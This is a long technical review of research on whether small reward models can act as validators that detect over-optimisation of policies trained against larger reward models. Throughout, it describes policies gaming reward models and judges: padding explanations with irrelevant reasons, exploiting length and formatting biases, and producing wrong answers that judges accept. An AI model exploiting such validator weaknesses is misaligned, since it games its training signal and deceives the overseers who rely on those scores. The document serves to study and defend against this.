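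*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a result that challenges both views. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judged its own answers without showing any reasoning, and was trained on those verdicts. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Other judges also accepted many of the wrong answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 77% of them, up from 57% before the training, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model accepted 57%, up from 48%. Even when three judges from different model families all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed. Neither a larger judge nor one from a different family solved the problem, because all of them were judging whether the answer looked right.

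When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking, the share of wrong answers that the same model accepted fell from 72% to about 1%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its error rate limits how often it can accept one. This kind of independence therefore depends on the judge's ability. It also requires questions with one right answer, which rules out most of what reward models score.

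In a 2026 essay, Millidge draws on both views, calling for reward models that are "equally matched" with the policy and for verifiers with different training histories. Verifiers that use little compute would handle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to verifiers that use more.

### Where the views part

Four questions divide the two views, and experiments can answer all of them.

If small reward models match human preferences on ordinary answers barely more often than chance, and agreement keeps rising with model size, that favours the capability view, because independence can't make up for such low accuracy. If small models match human preferences almost as well as large ones do, the independence view is more plausible.

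If the capability view is right, small models will judge poorly after heavy optimisation. A small validator's average score will keep rising long after true quality has peaked, or will fall while the policy is still improving. If the score instead peaks at about the same time as true quality, and a larger validator does no better, then the validator's size is secondary.

The choice between the two views depends on whether small and large reward models make the same mistakes. If a small model whose data and pretraining differ from the large model's catches exploits that a small model with shared data and pretraining misses, that favours independence. Evidence for capability would be that the answers the large model scores too highly are also scored too highly by every smaller model, whatever its data and pretraining.

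Small validators are cheap to run, so a developer can use several. If together they do as well as one large validator, that supports the independence view, because averaging removes only the errors that they don't share. The developer would do better to choose capability if the small validators level off well below the large one, or if the policy learns to satisfy them after a few rounds of checking.

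## How closely small reward models match human preferences

Smaller reward models agree with people less often than larger ones do, and the size of the gap depends on what they are judging. When people pick the answer they like better, a model with a tenth of the parameters loses only a few percentage points of agreement. It usually loses more when one answer is right and the other only looks right. The evidence in this section comes from answers that were not optimised hard against a reward model.

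### The 2022 formula

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic team trained seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On comparisons about helpfulness, they found that agreement with the labellers roughly followed

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would agree with the labellers 72% of the time.

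The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, a model 100 times smaller loses 3.2 percentage points, and with base 10 it loses 1.4. The exchange rate between size and data is the same in either case. Cutting the data by a factor x costs as much as shrinking the model a hundredfold when

0.015 log(x) = 0.007 log(100)

which gives x = 100^(7/15), or about 8.6. A developer who makes the validator 100 times smaller therefore loses as much agreement as one who keeps the large model but throws away 88% of the comparisons.

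Noise in the labels makes the accuracy gap between models look smaller than it is. The Anthropic researchers agreed with their own labellers on only about 63% of pairs. If one label in five is wrong at random, a model that identifies the better answer 90% of the time will match the labels 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A model that identifies it 80% of the time will match them 68% of the time, so a real gap of 10 points appears as a gap of 6.

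The formula also failed when the team trained on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. The team suspected this was because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. If so, a validator might need to be roughly as large as the policy it judges, but the team did not test this.

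Small models were also worse at learning two standards at once. The team trained models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which often conflict. When they gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. This is a reason to give a small validator a narrow task.

Increasing the size of the reward model didn't remove every weakness. On a separate set of comparisons, the team's best reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, but it was very confident in three of its mistakes. In each, it preferred a thorough but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer was a fluent account of US presidential elections with subtle mistakes.

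### One dataset, several sizes

More recently, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all on the same 26 million comparisons. People had carefully checked a small part of the data, and language models used those human judgments as examples when labelling more. Four of the reward models started from Qwen3, a family of open language models from Alibaba, so they differ mainly in size. The table gives percentage scores for three of these four and for INF-ORM, an earlier reward model with 70 billion parameters.

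| Benchmark | What the reward model has to do | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B | INF-ORM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 95.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the best of several answers on harder tasks, such as spotting factual errors | 61.3 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| PPE Preference | Predict which answer users of the website Chatbot Arena voted for | 65.3 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 64.2 |
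| PPE Correctness | Tell right from wrong answers to questions with a checkable solution | 68.3 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 64.4 |
| RMB | Judge helpfulness and harmlessness in many everyday situations | 74.5 | 78.1 | 81.2 | 70.5 |
| RM-Bench | Prefer the more accurate answer, whatever its style | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct answer to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding | 67.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
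| Average | | 70.9 | 75.2 | 79.3 | 73.8 |

Increasing the model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises the average score by 8.4 points, and the 1.7-billion model already achieves half of that gain. The 1.7-billion model also beats the 70-billion model on average and on five of the seven benchmarks. Even the smallest model slightly beats the 70.4 average of GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024 that the researchers prompted to act as a judge.

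The better data explains much of this. When the researchers added 12 million unchecked comparisons, the result was no better than their starting model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on an early version of the checked data overtook the 70-billion-parameter model after only 290,000 comparisons. These results show that some comparisons are worth more than others, which the 2022 formula doesn't account for.

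The loss from shrinking is smallest on PPE Preference, at 5.3 points. Guessing would score 50%, so the 0.6-billion model keeps about three quarters of the 8-billion model's advantage over guessing. The loss is largest on RewardBench 2, at 16.9 points, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because RewardBench 2 involves picking the best of several answers, which magnifies differences. If a model's mistakes are independent and it gets 90% of pairs right, it will rank one good answer above three bad ones 73% of the time (0.9³). At 80% of pairs, it will do so 51% of the time, so a 10-point gap on pairs becomes a 22-point gap.

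The format can't fully explain the loss, because the loss also varies greatly within RewardBench 2. It is 5.4 points on maths but 21.6 on factual accuracy, where the small model scores 58.2 and the large one 79.8. It is 38.9 points on Ties, which partly tests the size of the gaps between scores. The Ties result is a concern for a developer who wants to veto answers using a threshold, because a threshold depends on the size of the scores and not just their order.

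The maths results are also surprising on JudgeBench, where the 0.6-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models both score 82.1. On coding, the smaller model scores 59.5 and the larger one 73.8. Differences of a few points on this benchmark probably mean little, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model beats a 4-billion-parameter one from the same series.

The breakdown of RM-Bench by difficulty is the most informative result for a validator. On the easy pairs, where the more accurate answer also has the more attractive style, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 90.3 and the 8-billion-parameter model 91.9. On the hard pairs, where the less accurate answer has the more attractive style, the scores drop to 54.8 and 70.1. The smallest model is close to guessing on these pairs, but the 70-billion-parameter model does no better, at 54.0, so size alone didn't make it robust to style.

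### Better at facts, no better at taste

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of sizes in *WorldPM*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of replies from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, treating the reply with more votes as the better one. During training, they measured the models' average penalty under the Bradley-Terry formula on pairs from other sources.

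Some of these pairs contained a deliberately flawed answer, such as one with an inserted factual error or a well-written one that was off topic. All three models steadily improved at spotting these during training, and larger models did better. Size made a bigger difference on questions with a right answer. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests of this kind, while the 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 1.5-billion model improved on none.

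The results for taste were quite different. No model improved steadily on votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators, or labels from GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results differed markedly from theirs.

On these tests, a 7-billion-parameter validator matches human taste about as well as a 72-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model judges content better but gives less weight to style, and that the two effects cancel out. If so, the similar scores don't show that the smaller model is as good a validator.

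They found support for this in the forum data. Longer replies tended to get more votes, but the models favoured length more than the voters did. Very early in training, the models were right on 82% of pairs where the longer reply had won but only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose. The models had first learned to prefer longer replies and needed many examples to learn when shorter ones won. More data and more parameters both weakened this bias. A model that no longer has the bias loses points on a test whose labellers prefer long answers.

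The researchers checked this by adjusting the scores for style. For each pair, they took the difference between the model's two scores and added a weighted sum of the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They chose the weights that best fitted the test labels, so that every model benefited from style as much as it could and any remaining difference between models should come from content. After the adjustment, the 72-billion model beat the 7-billion one on taste, except on GPT-4's labels, where it was still slightly behind.

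The researchers found the same pattern when they used the models to choose the best of 256 answers. The 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter model. A judge whose instructions mentioned conciseness clearly preferred the larger model's choices. Another judge, which was asked for the best answer from a human point of view, showed no clear preference until the researchers corrected for length.

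Policies often exploit length to earn more reward, so length bias matters when choosing a validator. A small validator can match human votes well partly because it shares the voters' bias toward long answers. If a developer compares candidates only on such votes, a larger validator may seem no better than a small one, even though it would reward padding less.

Style also accounts for much of the smaller model's difficulty in detecting factual errors. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models on about 800,000 preference comparisons, without the forum data. When one answer in a pair contained an inserted factual error, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer 57% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter model 77%. Adjusting for style raised these rates to 82% and 86%. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit of a larger validator by correcting a small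 one's scores for length and formatting.

The improvement is probably overstated, though, because the researchers fitted the weights to the labels of the same test. If the correct answers in a test happen to be shorter, the fitted weights will favor shorter answers and raise the model's score. In one coding test, the correct answers from Claude 3 Haiku were so often the shorter ones that the team left that model's answers out. A developer would have to fit the correction on separate human comparisons, and it might stop working once the policy's answers became longer than any in those comparisons.

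The correction doesn't make up for knowledge the smaller model lacks either. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter model by only 2 points on Chatbot Arena votes but by 11 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The two models were almost equal on competition maths.

### Same size, very different results

Size is a poor predictor of quality among reward models from different families. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters into reward models, using the same small dataset of human judgments, and tested them on RewardBench. A model based on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 78.6, while one based on Falcon3 with 1.7 billion scored 53.9, not far above guessing. The Qwen model also beat several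 models with 7 billion parameters, including one based on Mistral that scored 77.6.

How a model is trained after pretraining also affects its score as a reward model. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9. One built on a version trained to follow instructions from examples scored 84.2. When that version was trained further on preferences and on problems with checkable answers, the resulting reward model scored lower, at 80.2. All three models have the same architecture and pretraining.

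Larger reward models still tended to score higher. The researchers fitted a formula to predict a reward model's score from its base model's properties, and the only useful predictors were the number of parameters and four benchmark results. Within the Qwen2.5 family, scores rose from 59.0 at 0.5 billion parameters to 78.6 at 1.5 billion, 80.8 at 3 billion and 86.5 at 7 billion. Most of the gain came between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so there may be a size below which quality falls quickly.

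That point seems to depend on the amount of training data. The 0.6-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million comparisons scored 85.2 on the same benchmark, 8.5 points behind their 8-billion model. In the study by Ahrabian and colleagues, which used little data, the gap between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion models was 27.5 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different generations of Qwen and because the 8-billion model, at 93.7, had little room to improve. Still, it suggests that a very small validator needs far more training data than the few thousand comparisons a developer might hold back for it.

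The choice of base model also mattered when data was plentiful. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 on the same comparisons as their Qwen3 model of the same size. The Llama model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, and the Qwen model averaged 79.3. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, the Llama model scored 86.5 and the Qwen model 70.1. Changing the base model therefore helped about as much as making the Qwen model 13 times larger.

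That ranking doesn't hold in every test. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then four requests, each suited to one answer. For example, one request asks for a definition of armed robbery for a legal document, and another asks for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop. The reward model should prefer the formal answer for the first and the chatty one for the second. The Qwen-based model from Liu and colleagues picked the right answer in 70% of pairs, and the Llama-based one did so in 68%. Another reward model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 50%, the same as guessing.

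The Qwen-based model put the right answer first about 49% of the time, as did a language model with 235 billion parameters that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the four answers. The smaller model was also much more consistent. When the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, it ranked all four answers in the same order 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the larger model. These results support using small models trained for the job over large ones that are only prompted. The smallest model in the test had 7 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show how much smaller a validator could be. Language models also wrote all the requests and answers, so real users might rank the reward models differently.

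Large models do better in comparisons that keep the method fixed. With the ranking prompt that Zhou and Li used, language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got at most 58% of pairs right, and the one with 235 billion got 70%. Liu and colleagues also list results for J1, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its 70-billion version beats its 8-billion version by 6 points on PPE Preference and by 13.7 on PPE Correctness. This fits the finding from *WorldPM* that size helps more with correctness than with taste. The pattern is much fainter among the small Qwen3 models, where the 0.6-billion version scores 5.3 points below the 8-billion version on PPE Preference and 6.8 below it on PPE Correctness. Size may matter more for models that reason before giving a verdict than for those that only return a score, but no study has tested this directly.

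### What a small validator would notice

Even very small reward models can recognise a plainly better reply. On the ordinary chat pairs in RewardBench, the 0.5-billion-parameter model that Ahrabian and colleagues trained was right 89.9% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family was right 94.7% of the time. The gap was much wider on pairs with a subtly flawed answer designed to mislead (45.6% and 72.8%) and on reasoning pairs (48.4% and 90.7%), so a developer who tested only the chat pairs would miss most of the difference between the two models.

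The effect on a validator's usefulness can be estimated with a simple calculation. Suppose people prefer a new version of the policy to the old one on 60% of prompts, and that the validator's mistakes are random, so that it is as likely to wrong one version as the other. If the validator agrees with people on a share p of pairs, it will prefer the new version on this share of prompts:

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)

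With the PPE Preference scores of the Qwen3 models, this comes to 53.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter validator and 54.1% for the 8-billion one. To be reasonably sure that the new version is ahead (by two standard errors), the developer needs about 1,070 prompts with the small validator and 590 with the large one. The small model has 13 times fewer parameters, so it probably still takes much less compute, even with the extra prompts. When ranking versions by general appeal, more prompts can make up for most of what a small validator loses.

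The same calculation gives a much worse result when style and accuracy conflict. With the scores from the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the developer would need about 10,900 prompts with the small validator and 620 with the large one. The assumption that mistakes are random is also least plausible here. If the new version has only learned to write longer answers with more headings, a validator that gives such answers higher scores will make most of its mistakes in that version's favour. It could then rank the new version higher even if people prefer the old one, and adding prompts would not correct the ranking.

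Before relying on a small validator, a developer can test whether it judges answers mainly by their appearance by measuring its agreement with people separately on pairs where they chose the shorter or plainer answer. If the validator does much worse on those pairs than on others, it has mostly learned what good answers tend to look like. Such a validator can catch a policy that has become rude or incoherent, but not one whose answers have become more polished and less true.

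## Whether small models still judge well after heavy optimisation

No published experiment appears to show directly whether a small validator can tell when a policy trained against a larger reward model starts to get worse. In the closest experiment, from 2022, larger validators separated strong policies from weak ones more sharply than small validators did. But the policies had all reached the same point in training, so the result doesn't show which validators would have caught a decline. Most other evidence comes from small models that a policy was optimising against, and judging well is much harder in that role than in a validator's.

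### Seven validators for every policy

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the 2022 experiment. The Anthropic team split the data in half and trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on each half. They then trained policies against one set of reward models and used the other set as validators. In one series, policies of all seven sizes trained against the 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Every validator scored every policy throughout training, giving 49 policy-validator pairs in each series.

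In the largest pair, the reward model and the validator each had 52 billion parameters. Their average scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model's average was higher. The team took this to mean that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model, which had become overconfident about the answers.

A gap of this kind doesn't show when the policy started to get worse, or whether it did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a training run in which the reward came from a checklist of medical criteria, and a separate gold score measured quality on harder medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them, already 29 points, widened to 44. A developer who stopped at the first sign of a gap would have missed much of the improvement. The Anthropic experiment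 has no human ratings to show where the policies peaked, because the team was using validators to avoid the cost of collecting those ratings.

In the second series, policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model. Here a large validator detected the over-optimisation of a small reward model, which is the opposite of what Millidge proposed.

### Separating policies and catching a decline

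To compare validators of different sizes, the team plotted the score each one gave after 200,000 samples against the size of the policy. The line was steeper for larger validators, and the team concluded that larger validators are "significantly more capable of distinguishing policy performance".

Ranking policies of different sizes is a different skill from the one a developer needs, which is judging whether a policy is still improving as training continues. A policy with 52 billion parameters writes far better answers than one with 13 million, so a validator can rank the two correctly even if its scores don't show whether the larger policy was better at 150,000 samples or at 200,000. A small validator might rank all seven policies correctly and still give its highest score to the last, over-optimised version of each. Every validator scored the policies throughout training, so the team could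 have checked this, but they published the comparison across validator sizes for only one point in training.

The steepness of the line is also hard to interpret, because different reward models don't share a scale. The team subtracted each model's average score on a common set of answers, which aligns their zero points but not their spreads. Suppose a small validator gives two policies average scores 0.2 apart, and its scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose a large validator's averages are 0.6 apart, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The large validator's line is three times as steep, but with either validator, it takes about 50 answers from each policy to separate the average scores by two standard errors.

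The slope is probably still informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 1 always means a 73% chance of being preferred, so a well-calibrated model that can't tell two policies apart will give them similar scores. A validator that judges less well would be expected to produce a flat line, which fits the team's finding that smaller models agree with people less often. The slope would be better evidence if the team had divided it by the spread of the scores.

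*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* avoids the problem of scale by standardising the scores, so that two reward models that would order policies the same way count as equal. It then compares the whole distribution of scores on 2,000 unseen instructions, every 300 training steps. It uses the whole distribution because averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers, which most influence what the policy learns next. The method measures how much two models differ, but a developer would still have to find out which of them is right.

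The design of the Anthropic experiment limits what it can show about small validators. The team capped answers at 32 tokens, or about two short sentences, so a policy had no room to exploit length. This probably made the small validators look better, because they tend to be more easily swayed by long answers. In addition, 52-billion-parameter models had written nearly all of the answers in the human comparisons, so the small policies' clumsier answers were unfamiliar to every validator. Part of the difference in slope may therefore reflect how models of different sizes react to unfamiliar text.

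The third limitation, which the team stressed, is that the reward model and the validator may fail on the same answers. The same crowdworkers had produced both halves of the comparisons, and Eisenstein and colleagues later argued that shared pretraining makes a test like this understate the problem. If both models overrate an answer, no gap appears between their scores, so the policy may have started exploiting the reward model well before 150,000 samples.

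### What the crowdworkers preferred

In a separate project, the Anthropic team compared a reward model's scores with human judgments while retraining its models about once a week on new comparisons. Crowdworkers held conversations with saved versions of the policy and chose between their replies. The team turned these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and converted the reward model's scores to the same scale (one point of score is about 174 Elo points). The crowdworkers' choices showed that the policy improved considerably during training, but much less than the reward model's scores had predicted.

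To find out why, the team gave the reward model the crowdworkers' conversations, and its predictions came much closer to their ratings. During training, the policy had only added one reply to a conversation written by other models, but in the crowdworkers' test the competing policies had also written the earlier replies. A large part of the shortfall therefore came from testing on the wrong kind of conversation. A validator of any size would make this mistake if the developer gave it the same prompts.

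The team also checked whether adding up score differences caused the shortfall. If version A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 98% of the time, which may be too high even if both 2-point differences are right. Counting only which reply the reward model preferred, not by how much, made little difference. The rest of the shortfall is presumably real error by the reward model.

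Judging also became harder as the answers improved. The team's final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from their early models, 70% of pairs selected by best-of-n, and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. It had trained on all three kinds of answer, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for the drop. Agreement would probably fall further for a validator that has never trained on the policy's latest answers.

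### Where true quality peaks

Gao and colleagues could follow true quality much further because they used a 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained each of the smaller reward models on 90,000 of these. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. They scaled the gold scores so that the original policy's answers average 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

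Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The gold score R followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β measures the harm that builds up later. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

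At the peak of each curve, the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βe^(α/β − 1)

(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest gold score, but it is the distance at which that score occurs.)

The harmful term β shrank smoothly as the optimised reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size. Policies could therefore be optimised further against larger reward models before quality fell. If α is 1 and a larger reward model cuts β from 0.25 to 0.2, the best-of-n peak moves from d = 2 to d = 2.5, and quality at the peak rises from 1 to 1.25.

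### What a validator has to locate

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality under best-of-n peaks at a KL of 4, which corresponds to drawing about 150 answers per prompt. An ideal validator's average score would peak there too. A validator that overrates some of the same answers as the optimised reward model might register all of the improvement but only part of the harm. The table shows what a developer would see if the validator registered 80% or 50% of the harm. The numbers are illustrative.

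| Answers per prompt | KL | True quality | Validator registering 80% of the harm | Validator registering half of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.16 | 1.91 |

The average score from the validator whose scores reflect 80% of the harm peaks at about 1,400 answers, where true quality is still 0.94, so relying on it loses little quality. The other validator's average is still rising at 60,000 answers and would peak at about 24 million, where the answers would be no better than the original policy's.

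Low sensitivity is much less of a problem if it affects improvement and harm equally. If a validator registers a tenth of each, its curve is a tenth as high but still peaks in the right place. Finding that peak takes many answers, though. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 1, an ideal validator needs about 3,700 answers at each setting to tell n = 147 from n = 1,000 by two standard errors, and the insensitive one needs about 370,000. Detecting severe over-optimisation takes far fewer answers. An ideal validator needs about 70 at each setting to tell n = 147 from n = 60,000.

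Harm that the validator misses matters more in reinforcement learning. With the same α and β, true quality peaks at d = e³, or about 20. The score from a validator that detects 80% of the harm peaks at d = e⁴, or about 55, where the formula gives a true quality of exactly zero, back where it started. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The developer would therefore train for 2.7 times as long as they should and lose everything the training had gained. The exact factor depends on α and β, which differ between the two methods in practice, but because the peak depends exponentially on α/β, it will always be sensitive to harm that the validator misses.

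### Small models as targets

Gao and colleagues measured β for the reward model that the policy was optimising, so their results don't show what a small validator would detect. Whenever a small reward model failed in their experiments, best-of-n or reinforcement learning had been optimising against it, and they measured the failure with a larger reward model.

One of their examples shows why this matters. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a reward model with 12 million parameters to pick the best answer. With 10 answers to choose from, it picked a sponge. With 100, it picked a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. As a target, the small model did badly because the search went through 100 answers and found one it overrated. A policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter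 model would have no particular reason to talk about tornadoes, so this mistake would do little harm if the small model were only a validator. (The gold model made mistakes of its own. With 30,000 answers the small model picked a pothole, and the gold model scored that above the sponge.)

The trend with size may still partly apply to validators. Gao and colleagues attributed most of β to answers that had drifted away from the reward model's training data. A validator has to score the same unfamiliar answers, even though the optimisation didn't select them for the validator's mistakes. If small models become unreliable sooner as answers drift, a small validator will too.

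A reward model's size may matter only because it affects how well the model has learned. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same average penalty on new comparisons would judge equally well under optimisation, even if one was small and trained on plenty of data and the other was large and trained on little. They compared such models at n = 1,000 and found what they called weak evidence for this. If the same is true of validators, a developer can choose one by its measured penalty, regardless of its size.

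In the same experiments, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Guessing gives a penalty of 0.693, and a model trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686. Going through the same 2,000 four times lowered the penalty only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. A validator therefore needs several thousand different comparisons of its own.

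Giving those comparisons to a validator leaves fewer for the main reward model, but the loss seems to be small. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With a large enough KL budget, the best improvement a policy could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, up to 300,000. By their formula, giving half of the 300,000 to a validator would reduce the attainable improvement by less than 3%.

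Two more recent studies disagree about whether a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicts how well it judges under heavy optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter reference judge then rated the policies. Larger judges produced better policies. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, each doubling in size raised the policy's rating by about 136 Elo points, enough for the better policy to win 69% of comparisons. But a judge's accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of its policy. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, yet they produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Further training raised one judge's accuracy from 79% to 82%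 but made it a worse training signal.

Wang, by contrast, found that better judges were fooled less. Wang measured how reliably each judge scored correct solutions above wrong ones before any training against it. Across twelve combinations of policy and judge, this reliability had a correlation of −0.69 with how much the judge was eventually fooled. The findings may differ because Wang tested the judges on the policy's own solutions, while Raychev and colleagues tested theirs on stories by people. The tasks also differ, and the reference judge for the stories may have favoured judges that worked the way it did. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of those stories, it preferred the reference judge's favourites in 42, which is inconclusive. Still, a developer choosing a validator would do well to test it on answers from the policy it will judge.

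Raychev and colleagues also found that 94% of the stories in one run had the same opening line, even though the reference judge rated the run highly. The usual kind of validator looks at only one or two stories at a time, so even a larger one wouldn't detect this repetition. Counting repeated lines across the stories would detect it.

### Which errors a policy exploits

Some reward model errors are much more dangerous than others. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this on a task where a program can calculate the true score of every answer. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, citing the features of the situation that decided it. There were ten features and 124,416 possible situations. The program could list every minimal set of features that was enough to determine the decision,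 so it could penalise explanations that left out a real reason or added an irrelevant one.

The researchers then damaged this scoring program in seven ways and trained policies against each damaged version, using the intact program to measure the true score. Training against the intact program raised the policy's score from 0.73 to an average of 0.87.

Two of the damaged versions had no penalty for irrelevant reasons, and the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. One late explanation cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. The version that checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to determine the decision gave the trained policy 0.94, while the policy's true score had fallen to 0.67. The other version, which checked only how many of the real reasons the explanation included, gave 0.97 against a true score of 0.69.

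A program damaged so that it checked only whether the explanation named the right decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the policy had nothing left to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors in reading the explanation weakened training, but the harm levelled off as they became more frequent. The policy reached 0.82 with 5% errors per feature, 0.68 and 0.65 in two runs with 15%, and 0.64 with 30%. A program missing one rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low by the end, but it still ranked them in nearly the right order, so policies trained against it did as well as those trained against the intact program.

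Random errors that would spoil a training target do much less harm in a validator, because they mostly cancel when its scores are averaged. A validator that gives full marks to everything can't detect problems, but the developer can see that it is failing. Failing to penalise padding is dangerous in both roles. If training against the main reward model has led the policy to pad its responses, the scores from a validator with the same weakness will show an improvement.

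Arunkumar and colleagues didn't make any of their programs worse by shrinking a model, so their results apply to small validators only if we know which errors small validators make. The tests on ordinary answers are discouraging, because the smallest Qwen3 reward model was close to guessing when the less accurate answer had the more attractive style. That looks more like a failure to penalise padding than random noise.

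The size of the damage also varied a great deal. Training on the version that checked only for enough reasons gave results 0.22 worse than training on the intact program in the original runs, but only 0.02 to 0.10 worse in ten repetitions with other software and models. The results were worse every time, and the researchers couldn't explain why the size of the difference changed.

The researchers could, however, predict before any training which kind of failure would occur. They wrote explanations with known faults and measured how often each damaged program preferred the worse of two explanations. The program that checked only whether there were enough reasons did so 21% of the time, and the program with a missing rule did so 4% of the time. A developer could test a candidate validator in the same way, by padding good answers, inserting mistakes into others and checking whether the scores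 fall.

### Near misses since 2022

No research from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the Anthropic experiment with small validators. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews how the safety of language models changes with size, still relies on Gao and colleagues for the effect of reward model size on over-optimisation. It adds a comparison in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion, but that comparison involved no separate reward model.

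The closest thing to a direct test comes from Wang's study, in which a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters scored wrong solutions that had fooled Qwen judges. The largest Qwen judge had 7 billion parameters, so in that case a smaller model from another family was checking a policy trained against a larger one. For solutions that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges, the Llama judge's acceptance rate was higher than its rate for ordinary wrong solutions by 7% to 36% of the gap between that ordinary rate and 100%. If the Llama judge accepts 45% of ordinary wrong solutions, as it did for one of the policies, this means it accepts between 49% and 65% of those that fooled the larger judges.

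The small judge therefore kept some of its ability to reject wrong answers, although it had little to begin with. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter judge are also somewhat unreliable, because the marking program misread some correct solutions and counted them as wrong. More importantly, Wang scored only the solutions that had fooled a judge, so nobody knows whether the Llama judge's average over all the policy's solutions would have fallen when the policy's accuracy did.

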